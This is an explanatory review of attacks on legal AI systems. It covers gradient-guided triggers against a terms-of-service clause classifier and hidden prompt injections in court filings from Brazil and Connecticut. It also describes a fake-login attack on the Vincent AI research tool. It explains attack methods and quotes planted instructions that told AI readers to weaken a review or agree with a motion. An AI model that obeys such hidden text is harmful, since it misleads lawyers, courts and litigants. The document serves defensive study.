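# Gradient-based attacks and prompt injection against legal AI, and how well the defences hold

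## Which legal AI systems can be attacked, and by whom?

Legal AI systems are programs that sort contract clauses, predict how a court will rule, answer questions about legal documents, or find cases and statutes. Much of the text they process comes from someone with a stake in the result, such as the other side of a deal, an opposing litigant, or a company writing its own terms of service. In an adversarial attack, someone writes or alters text to make the system get something wrong.

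Researchers have studied two main ways to attack legal AI systems. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates how a model's error changes as each word of the input changes, and uses the result to search for words that mislead the model. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Prompt injection requires no mathematics. The attacker writes an instruction in ordinary language and places it where a language model will process it, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the user. Developers have responded with filters, special training for the models, and limits on what a misled system can do. How well these defences work depends on the system and on what the attacker knows about it.

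### Four kinds of system

A clause classifier gives each clause of a document a label from a fixed list. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, studied one that labels clauses in online terms of service as fair or unfair, so that software can warn consumers who don't read them. They built it from LEGAL-BERT, a public language model for legal text, and a public set of 100 contracts in which legal experts had labelled 20,417 clauses. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes a version of the task that distinguishes eight types of potentially unfair clause, such as those that let the provider change the terms unilaterally.

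A judgment predictor takes the facts of a case and outputs a likely result, such as whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) attacked several early predictors and found that none withstood the attacks. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) describes a LEGAL-BERT predictor that changed at least 14.40% of its judgments under attack. These models were small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to the systems a court might buy today.

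Large language models answer questions about a whole contract or filing in free text, which gives an attacker more ways to spoil the answer. For example, a summary can leave out a clause even though every sentence in it is true. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), a study of contract review, uses the example of a lawyer who might ask whether a supplier's draft contains a service-level agreement. All three researchers work at Ivo AI, which gives them close knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in it.

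Research tools retrieve cases and statutes. The European Commission describes one that analyses the facts of a case, helps a judge identify the relevant laws and precedents, and suggests how they apply. Such a tool depends on both a model and a collection of documents, and an attacker may be able to reach either.

### How outside text reaches the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes everything else from those numbers. Because the numbers can change by small amounts, an attacker can use gradients to calculate which changes would increase the model's error.

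A whole passage can have an embedding too. Many research tools use these embeddings in a retrieval pipeline, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. The software splits a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, picks the passages whose embeddings lie closest, and gives their text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. A planted document works only if the search selects a passage from it and that passage then influences the answer.

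The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the document as a single stream of tokens. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert for lawyers, stress that no enforced boundary separates trusted instructions from the material under analysis. An attacker can type a harmful instruction into the tool (direct prompt injection) or put it in a document that the model later processes for someone else (indirect prompt injection).

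Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads. They found that instructions on a web page could affect the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser even when the user could not see them, and they listed false summaries and theft of private data among the possible results. The products they studied have since changed, but the route of attack is the same. Indirect injection matters more for legal work than direct injection does, because the person typing into a law firm's contract tool is normally on the firm's side, but the person who wrote the contract may not be.

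### Who attacks, and what they can see

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they control, what they can observe and what they want. Legal AI systems face at least four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Controls | Can observe | Wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty to a contract | The draft it sends, including formatting and hidden text | The comments and edits that come back; more if it can buy the same tool | A clause omitted from the review, or a false answer about one |
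| Litigant or litigant's lawyer | Filings, exhibits and documents produced to the other side | The opponent's reply or the court's decision, rarely the tool's own output | A shallow review, a wrong prediction, a false citation that passes unchallenged |
| Drafter of consumer terms | The whole text, which it can reword and test again | The label, perhaps with a score, if the checker is public; the weights if the model is | The label "fair" on an unfair clause |
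| Outsider who plants a document | A web page, an email, or an entry in a collection that the tool searches | Whatever the tool shows any user | A false citation, a wrong answer, or leaked data |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Heimann and colleagues treated the counterparty as the attacker in their tests. Xu and colleagues chose the drafter of consumer terms, who gains directly if unfair clauses get past automated screening. A court sanction is on record for litigants, but Heimann and colleagues found few documented injections against contract tools, so they had to plant their own.

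Research on attacks by outsiders has mostly studied general assistants. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that the attacker needs only to place content somewhere in the system's information environment, and never needs access to the channel between user and model. How easy this is with a legal tool depends on what the tool searches. Outsiders have few ways to add content to an official database of judgments, but many if the tool also searches the open web or a firm's inbox. To leak data, the attacker also needs the tool to have some way of sending information out.

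### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can inspect. With white-box access, they have the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and can compute gradients directly. (Xu and colleagues also include the architecture and the training data in their definition.) Anything less is black-box access. Some black-box systems return a score with each answer, such as a 73% probability that a clause is unfair. An attacker can then change a word, see whether the score moves, and repeat until the system makes an error, though this takes many queries. Other systems return only the answer, so the attacker learns nothing until the answer flips.

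A counterparty may get even less feedback than that. It sends a draft, waits a week, and gets back edits that a lawyer has reviewed. It cannot tell which edits came from the software, which makes it hard to search for an attack that works.

When a legal AI system's model is closed, an attacker can sometimes compute gradients on another model instead. This is most direct when the product is built on an open legal model. Xu and colleagues built their classifier from a public model and public data, so a company drafting its terms could build a near copy and attack it in private. They also derived weaker triggers from the training data alone, without gradients.

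Many systems put a small separate model, or filter, in front of the main one to flag suspected injections. All eleven filters that Heimann and colleagues tested have public weights, so an attacker who can find out or guess which of them a firm uses has white-box access to that filter, even if the main model is closed. Text that gets past the filter must still mislead the main model.

An attacker with neither can use a substitute, which is any available model that does a similar task. They search for text that misleads the substitute and hope that it also misleads the real target, an effect researchers call transfer. Transfer has to be tested for each pair of models. The search can happen well before the attack. Xu and colleagues point out that a universal trigger, a short token sequence that misleads a model when inserted into almost any input, works without access to the model at the time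 of the attack. One person with the weights could find a trigger and pass it on to people who have never trained a model.

Plain-language injection avoids most of these difficulties. Greshake and colleagues observed that it takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. A counterparty or litigant is therefore more likely to use it than a gradient-based attack. Gradient-based attacks are a more realistic worry when the attacker has time to test against a known model. Drafters of consumer terms and people studying a public filter are both in this position.

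### What is peculiar to law

An AI contract reviewer cannot skip a suspicious contract, because that untrusted text is what the user wants examined. Many other applications can do without suspicious outside text. For example, an assistant that finds an odd web page can use another one.

Contracts also consist largely of statements about what people shall and shall not do, so a filter that reacts to imperative language will react to nearly all of them. Heimann and colleagues add that some directives in a contract may legitimately address AI reviewers. The filter needs to catch sentences that try to control the review without authority, but the wording may not show which ones do. Nine of the fourteen insertions they tested give unauthorised orders of this kind. Three more give no order, and instead assert something or claim an authority that the writer lacks. The other two are harmless controls.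 Filter developers do not set out to catch such assertions and claims, but a reviewer that accepts one will still go wrong.

In litigation, attacks are harder to distinguish from legitimate persuasion because a brief is meant to influence its reader. A one-sided account of the facts is advocacy even if it misleads a model, but an instruction in white text on a white page is an attack because it can only work on a reader that is not human.

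The questions put to legal AI systems are predictable, which helps an attacker. Anyone who has negotiated a few supply contracts can guess that the other side will ask about liability caps and termination, and can write the planted text to suit. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) attacks the documents rather than the prompts, on the grounds that legal and regulatory queries are often fixed while the documents may be noisy or adversarial. Its attacks are random typing errors and automatic word substitutions, which are milder than what a hostile lawyer could write.

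People keep and read legal documents, which helps the defender. Both parties to a contract keep it on file, and a court filing goes on the record, where an opponent has strong reason to read it closely. An attacker who fails, or succeeds and is later found out, leaves signed evidence. Bush and Gray describe a Brazilian case in which a labour court fined two lawyers for a hidden instruction, although it had not worked.

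Gradient-based triggers also risk being noticed, because they tend to look wrong. Xu and colleagues asked 19 people to pick the altered sentence out of four. When a trigger contained word fragments or special symbols, participants found it more than 90% of the time, and some remarked that an apparent spelling error stood out in a legal text. Triggers made only of whole words were harder to spot. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' acquaintances. Participants also knew to look for something odd, whereas many firms buy these tools so that nobody has to read every page.

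### Measuring attacks and filters

Two rates recur throughout this research. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a filter flags.

An attack's success rate depends on which clauses count as attempts. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 unfair clauses, but only 17 after an attacker inserts a trigger into each. Counting all 100 clauses gives a success rate of 83%, but the classifier was already missing 20 of them before the attack. If it still misses those 20, the attack flipped 63 of the 80 clauses it had been catching, or 79%. The gap widens as the classifier gets worse. With a useless classifier, counting every clause gives a high success rate even if the attack has no effect. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a study of legal models that includes prompt injection,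 deals with this by reporting accuracy on clean text and accuracy under attack alongside the success rate.

A filter's false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per piece of text or per document. Most filters can process only a short stretch of text at once, so Heimann and colleagues cut each contract into pieces, usually of 512 tokens, and counted the whole contract as flagged if any piece scored above the filter's threshold. Counting by contract is right for a law firm, where one alarm is enough to send a document to a human, but it is a severe test because every piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags each piece with probability *p*, and the pieces are independent, a contract of *n* pieces raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 50 pieces, that is about 39%. Pieces of one contract resemble each other, so the true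 figure will differ, but a filter that works very well on short messages can still be unusable on long agreements.

The false positive rate and the attack success rate are each of little use alone. A filter that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. A low attack success rate may only reflect a static attack, one fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker revises the text to suit the defence and often succeeds more.

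### Risk-sensitive uses and the EU AI Act

How serious an error is depends on how the output is used. A use is risk-sensitive when the output directly informs a decision about someone's rights, the decision is hard to reverse, and nobody is likely to check the source. Greshake and colleagues warn that manipulation is more dangerous when users find the information hard to verify, as with large documents.

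The EU's AI Act lists some uses of AI in courts as high-risk. Point 8(a) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to concrete facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission cites the possible effects on democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial.

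The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 show that whether a legal AI tool is high-risk depends heavily on its function. Tools that draft judgments or select precedents by analysing the facts of a case are high-risk, but a search engine that finds cases by keyword or general area of law is not. Point 8(a) also covers only tools for judges and those acting for them, so it excludes a law firm's contract reviewer or a consumer group's clause classifier. Heimann and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran their tests on these two kinds of system.

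Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical measures must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording clearly covers a gradient-based trigger and, on a natural reading, a planted instruction. It is debatable whether a litigant, who is entitled to file documents, is an unauthorised third party, but the clause on adversarial inputs is not limited to attacks by such parties. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

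None of this applies yet. The rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and some guidance for lawyers still gives that date. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date for Annex III systems, including those for courts, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the underlying obligations unchanged.

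Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, and it covers quality management. The rest are still in development, so a court buying a drafting tool today has no harmonised EU test of whether the tool resists a hostile filing.

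## What attacks have courts and law firms seen so far?

The public record consists of a few court filings, most of them Brazilian, that contained hidden instructions, and a serious flaw that security researchers found in a legal research tool. The attackers wrote these instructions by hand in ordinary language. No known case involved gradients, and nobody has shown that any of the instructions changed an outcome.

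Schlegel, a judge on a Louisiana appeals court, raised the possibility in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* in November 2025, six months before the first of these cases. Schlegel explained that a PDF can contain text that readers don't see because it matches the background, is tiny, or sits just off the page, but that software still extracts. A litigant could use this hidden text to slant a summary, get a defective filing through an automated check, or have a case marked urgent. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped the warning would prove unnecessary.

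### The Parauapebas petition

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for a petition that contained white text on a white background. The text was an instruction to any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever the user asked for. The petition was an ordinary employment claim for about R$842,500 in overtime, severance and similar payments. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar association, quotes the judgment at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

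As worded, the instruction would have been most useful against a defence lawyer who gave the petition to a chatbot and asked for a draft answer, because contesting a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's job. English-language reports mostly describe an attack on the court's AI instead. Sagin lists the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and the judge as possible targets. The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no defence for the instruction to weaken.

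Reports disagree about who found the text. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, write that Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, and Tom's Hardware, in *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, also credit Galileu, although the law professor whose post Tom's Hardware reproduces wrote that the judge identified the command. Sagin writes that the judge noticed oddities in the document and exposed the sentence by changing the font colour. Sagin adds that, according to public documentation, Brazilian court systems rely mainly on human review and logs and generally don't screen incoming files automatically.

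Both accounts could be true, since software might have raised an alert that a judge then checked. But this is the only court case people cite as a success for automatic screening, and the evidence that it was one is weak.

The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (US$16,000), which was half the legal maximum, and reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. The instruction had done no harm, but the judge held that a lawyer commits the offence by filing a document containing the command, whether or not it works. The lack of harm did count in setting the fine. A rule normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge reasoned that it protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and that a lawyer who becomes an "agent of sabotage" against the court is no longer representing a client.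 The judge did not punish the client, because only the lawyers had control over the drafting.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut for alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a motion for default, which asks the court to rule against a party that has failed to respond as required. The motion included instructions, in white three- or four-point type, for any AI reviewing it to agree with it. Alston & Bird point out that Elliott also used this text to try to revive a motion the court had already denied.

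Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper. The court does not use AI to process documents, so the hidden instruction could not have influenced it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that after Spader ordered Elliott to explain the first hidden messages, Elliott's next filings contained more, including jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

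On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott can continue the lawsuit but must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. This remedy suits the attack because white text is lost when a document is printed. Spader called it "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", as quoted in QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026).

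Bush and Gray describe the order as apparently the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Spader had no American precedent to follow and relied on the court's inherent authority and on Connecticut's rule that anyone who signs a filing certifies that they make it in good faith. Spader mentioned the Parauapebas judgment only as an illustration. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) lists Spader's order as unpublished. The order also comes from a trial court, so its influence will depend on how persuasive other judges find it.

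The central argument is that the hidden text resembles an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge about a case, which courts forbid because the other side cannot hear or answer it. Spader wrote that statements meant to influence a decision must be made openly, and asked readers to imagine a party sending an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror. It did not matter that no AI was reading the text, because "the wrong lies in the attempt."

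This comparison works well for attacks on the court's own software, but less well for attacks on the opponent's software, because those messages are not meant for the court. The wording of the Parauapebas petition suggests that it targeted the opponent's software. The good-faith rule covers both situations, so it is the stronger basis for future cases.

The order welcomes ordinary use of AI by people without lawyers, so Spader also had to distinguish Elliott's conduct from it. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* quotes Spader as saying that courts read such people's filings generously, but only up to a limit. Connecticut's AI rule, adopted in June 2026, requires filers to check what an AI tool produces. Spader observed that a rule designed to catch unreliable output does not cover someone who manipulates the input.

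Elliott told Koebler that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems. By his account, if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if an AI encountered it, that would reveal the court was using one. The first claim is wrong, since Spader found the text without any AI. Testing whether software reads filings also doesn't require instructing it to produce a favourable result.

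### Later cases in Brazil

Most of the other known cases are Brazilian, possibly because Brazil's courts use a lot of AI, which gives litigants a target and court staff a reason to look for attacks. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, treats prompt injection as no longer merely hypothetical in its guidance of 9 June, *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026). Later that month, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

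The first detection at Brazil's Supreme Court followed in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the court's technology department alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin to hidden text in an appeal about a public-sector job. When voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, roughly US$600. The lawyer had already admitted hiding the text, saying the client knew nothing about it and citing distress that the lower courts had not examined the point. Zanin denied using AI to analyse cases.

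That text appeared twice, ran to more than 400 words, and had a heading that presented it as strong arguments for allowing the appeal. It set out the lawyer's case and suggested the outcome, and most of it would have been unremarkable if printed in black. Such a passage could lead a summary to give one side's points extra weight, yet a filter that looks for commands might find very little in it.

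*Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026), published on 1 October, reports a second case at the same court. Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition. The lawyer's client was being prosecuted over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when a crowd stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (RedeTV!, 2026), dated 3 November, describes an instruction in small print in a Supreme Court case, which may be one of these two cases or a third.

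Courts in both countries treat hidden instructions as worse than the more familiar problem of AI-invented citations. CIJMG (2026), an advisory body of the Minas Gerais courts, attributes invented citations to negligence and classes hidden prompts as deliberate procedural fraud. Spader likewise distinguished Elliott's conduct from a Connecticut Supreme Court case about fabricated citations, reasoning that Elliott had acted deliberately.

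### The flaw in Vincent AI

In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor reported an attack it had found on Vincent AI, a legal research assistant from vLex. Its report, *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, describes how hidden text in an uploaded document could make Vincent AI display a fake vLex login page over the user's chat. Any password typed into that page would have gone to the attacker.

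Related weaknesses allowed an attacker's code to run in the user's browser, and again whenever the user reopened the chat. The attacker might then have acted as that user inside vLex and read confidential client material. PromptArmor found no sign that an attacker could take over vLex's servers or move from one customer's data to another's. Its report describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims.

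PromptArmor told vLex about the problem before publishing. It reports that vLex made changes in line with its recommendations, and calls the response fast and effective. This account comes from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, not from vLex. PromptArmor still advised firms not to let users upload documents from unverified internet sources.

Lee and Wood, of the law firm Jones Walker, argue from this that research tools are a greater danger than courtroom injections. They compare Connecticut, Parauapebas and Vincent AI on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it and on what the model's output can do. Connecticut had no model to attack. In Parauapebas, on their account, screening stopped the text. Vincent AI had a model but no effective screening, and its output could show the user a working web page. An attacker only had to leave a document where a lawyer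 might pick it up, and did not need to be a party to any case.

They are right that the damage depends on what a tool can do, and a stolen password can expose far more than one bad summary can. But the comparison is between failed attacks by amateurs and a successful one by professionals, and the Parauapebas part relies on the disputed claim about Galileu.

The worst effects of the Vincent AI flaw were also the easiest to prevent, because a vendor can stop its product from running code that appears in an answer, whatever the model writes. Vendors have no comparable way to stop a slanted summary. The CNJ similarly says that output checks work when developers can define the forbidden content in advance, but that a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated. Courtroom injections may therefore cause less damage each time, but they are harder to rule out.

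### How common are hidden instructions?

The known cases don't show how often injections occur, because nobody knows how many documents people checked or how many injections they missed. In the cases described in detail, the attacker relied on crude formatting, and someone noticed it or went looking. An injection written openly as a contract clause would leave no white space to notice. Attacks in private practice are even less visible, because a law firm that finds hidden text in a counterparty's draft has no docket to record it on and may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

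The failures also do not show that legal AI resists these attacks, because there is no evidence that any model in these three cases acted on the hidden text or refused to. The Connecticut court had no AI, the Parauapebas defendant filed no answer, and Zanin denied using AI on the appeal.

Job applications provide the nearest measured comparison. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's note for employers, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés in which about 1% contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were false or copied information, such as invented skills, rather than instructions to the AI. That leaves fewer than about 200 résumés with hidden instructions, or under 0.1%.

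These figures don't transfer directly to law. A lawyer signs each filing and risks a fine and a disciplinary case, while a job applicant usually risks only rejection, but a lawsuit can be worth much more than a job. The balance between planted content and planted orders may be a better guide than the overall rate, since the first Supreme Court text in Brazil was mostly argument.

No comparable count is known for legal documents. The CNJ now asks courts to record each detection in the case file, noting the document, the type of hidden content and what the AI system did with it. These records could eventually make it possible to count detected attempts, but not missed ones.

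A better estimate would come from comparing the visible page with the extracted text in a random sample of filings. Sagin reports that Brazil's national repository held about 3.6 billion court documents in 2023, and predicts that any audit would easily find hidden text there. A search would probably find sentences addressed to an AI. But the repository stores documents as plain text, without font colours, so a hidden page of legal argument would look like any other page.

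## How do gradient attacks fool legal text classifiers?

The hidden instructions found in court filings targeted language models, which can follow instructions. A clause classifier only outputs a label, so it can't follow them. To change the label, an attacker has to find words that shift the model's calculation toward the wrong answer, and gradients make that search fast. The main legal experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and are mostly of historical interest, although small classifiers like the ones they tested still exist.

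### Loss and gradient

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a chosen label. For most classifiers, it is the negative logarithm of that label's probability. If a model gives the label "fair" a probability of 5%, the loss for "fair" is about 3.0. At 50% it is 0.7, and at 90% it is 0.1.

Developers train a model by computing the loss for the correct label and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text. For example, a company that wants an unfair clause to pass looks for wording that lowers the loss for "fair". Other attacks raise the loss for the correct label instead. With only two labels, both methods favour the same changes to any one clause, because lowering the probability of "unfair" raises the probability of "fair" by the same amount.

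Each token enters the model as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient for that token is a list of the same length. Each number in the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if the matching number in the embedding rose slightly. Training software already computes similar gradients by working backwards from the loss through every layer. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token in the text. The calculation requires the weights, so the attacker must have white-box access to the target or to a substitute.

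### Estimating the effect of a swap

Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient directly by making pixels slightly lighter or darker. Tokens don't allow this. Each has one fixed embedding, and a point a short distance away usually corresponds to no token at all. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got round the problem by using the gradient to estimate the effect of a complete swap. If *e* is the old token's embedding, *e*′ is the new one's, and *g* is the gradient at the old one, then:

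change in loss ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which means it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from the old embedding to the new one.

LEGAL-BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the old embedding is (1, 0), the gradient of the loss for "fair" is (0.5, −2), and the vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

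| New embedding | New minus old | Estimated change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −1.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0 × 0.5) + (−1 × −2) = +2 |

The attacker wants a lower loss, so they try the token (0, 1) first. They put it into the text, run the model and check the true loss, because the estimate is only reliable close to the old embedding and the new one may be far away. If the true loss falls by 0.4 for (0, 1) and by 1.1 for (2, 1), the second is the better choice. Attackers therefore usually test several of the best-scoring tokens.

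A clause of 60 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 1.8 million single-token swaps. Measuring the effect of each one exactly would take 1.8 million runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effects of all the swaps with one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication that takes little compute.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. Even when they counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence, they fooled it on more than 90% of articles. When they required only 50% confidence, they needed to change about 4% of the characters on average. An attacker who tried random characters and watched the output did much worse. Human readers' median accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the altered articles.

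### Triggers that work on many texts

A HotFlip attack on one clause has to start again for the next. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched instead for one short string that would mislead a model on almost any input. In the case of an unfair-clause detector, the attacker looks for the trigger *t* that minimises the average loss for "fair" over many unfair clauses *x*:

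minimise over *t*: average over *x* of *L*(fair, *f*(*t*; *x*))

Here *f*(*t*; *x*) is the model's output for clause *x* with the trigger inserted, and *L* is the loss.

The search starts from a meaningless trigger, such as one common word repeated. The attacker inserts it into a batch of clauses, computes the gradient at each trigger position and averages the gradients over the batch. The attacker then uses the swap formula to score every token in the vocabulary for each position. A beam search works through the positions from left to right, keeping the partial triggers with the best true loss at each step. It keeps several because the token that works best alone may work badly with its neighbours. The attacker repeats the process with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

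One string can work on texts that have little else in common, partly because classifiers learn shortcuts. Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The most effective words matched known biases in the training data. The models had learned that certain words usually go with certain labels, and they relied on this more than on the rest of the sentence.

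Shortcuts shared between models also help a trigger transfer from one to another. Wallace and colleagues built these triggers using two models and tested them on a third, which lost just as much accuracy on the same pairs. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that the same gradient-guided swaps are used both in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which forces a language model's output, and in attacks on the embedding models that search tools use.

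### An attack on unfair-clause detection

Xu and colleagues applied this method to the detector they had built from LEGAL-BERT. They split the 100 labelled contracts in CLAUDETTE, a public dataset, into 40 to train the detector, 40 to develop it and search for triggers, and 20 for the final test. No contract appeared in more than one group, so the triggers were tested on contracts that had not been used to find them. The test contracts contained 3,784 clauses, of which about 405 were unfair.

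Xu and colleagues call the attack "fairwashing". Before the attack, the detector labelled 80.1% of the unfair clauses as unfair. The table shows the percentage of the same clauses that it still labelled unfair after they inserted a trigger. One version of their search allowed any token, including word fragments and special symbols. The other excluded these to find triggers that look more natural.

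| Trigger length | Position in clause | Accuracy, any token | Accuracy, no fragments or symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 tokens | Beginning | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| 3 tokens | Middle | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| 3 tokens | End | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| 5 tokens | Beginning | 31.4% | 37.1% |
| 5 tokens | Middle | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| 5 tokens | End | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| 8 tokens | Beginning | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 8 tokens | Middle | 16.9% | 19.7% |
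| 8 tokens | End | 19.2% | 22.6% |

Trigger length mattered most. Going from three tokens to eight reduced the detector's performance by roughly another 40 percentage points, wherever the trigger was placed. Triggers at the beginning of a clause worked best, by about 12 points at five tokens but by much less at three and eight. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may give more weight to the start of a clause. Each figure comes from a single trigger, so differences of a point or two mean little. The more natural triggers were consistently weaker, but never by more than six points, so an attacker loses little effectiveness by avoiding the most conspicuous tokens.

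The paper reports the 80.1% baseline as an F1 score in its main text but as accuracy in its appendix. An F1 score combines the share of unfair clauses that the detector catches with the share of the clauses it flags that are actually unfair. The F1 scores for fair and unfair clauses, together with the size of the test set, imply that the detector caught about 78% of unfair clauses before the attack, so the discrepancy hardly changes the size of the drop. If the scores under attack were also F1 scores, the drop would be larger, because an F1 score of 16.9% would mean that the detector caught only about 11% of unfair clauses, assuming that it wrongly flagged as many fair clauses as before.

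The attack also works in reverse. Xu and colleagues put triggers at the beginning of fair clauses to make the detector classify them as unfair. The detector's score on these clauses fell from 97.7% to 69.8% with three trigger tokens, 47.6% with five and 9.0% with eight. A company has less obvious reason to do this, but it could hide a checker's real warnings among false alarms so that consumers stop trusting the checker.

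A company would also have to use the altered clause in its own contract. Many of the triggers contain words about trials and evidence that make no sense in terms of service. A court might find a clause with eight such words in the middle ambiguous, or refuse to enforce it. Xu and colleagues measured whether the label changed and whether readers noticed, but not whether the clause kept its legal effect. An attacker who needs an enforceable clause has fewer triggers to choose from, and the success rate for those is unknown.

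### Triggers without gradients

Xu and colleagues made triggers from the training data alone, using two measures to rank words by how strongly each was associated with the label "fair". Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict, and it tends to favour rare words. Local mutual information also accounts for how common the pair is. The top eight words lowered accuracy to about 76% when ranked by pointwise mutual information and to about 60% when ranked by local mutual information.

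An eight-word list therefore did about as much damage as a three-token gradient trigger, and much less than an eight-token one. This shows roughly how much white-box access helps an attacker. Hiding the weights would have prevented most of the damage, unless the attacker built a near copy of the detector. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger found on one copy of the detector works on another.

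In the 19-person study, readers found the list-based trigger harder to spot than an unrestricted gradient trigger of the same length, but easier than a trigger without fragments. They found the unrestricted triggers with 21% higher accuracy than the others, and 19% faster. Longer triggers were generally easier to find, so readers are most likely to notice the triggers that do the most damage to the detector.

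Better searches can make triggers more fluent. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for three-word triggers against a film review classifier. They kept only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalised phrases to which a language model gave a low probability. The resulting phrases cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. However, many of them are plainly praise or abuse. A human might also hesitate over a hostile review that opens with lavish praise, so the drop is not purely a fault in the classifier. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words for this reason, and their three-word triggers left accuracy at 24% to 29%. A legal version would face the same problem, because some of the natural phrases most likely to make a clause look fair really would make it fairer.

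### Word swaps against judgment predictors

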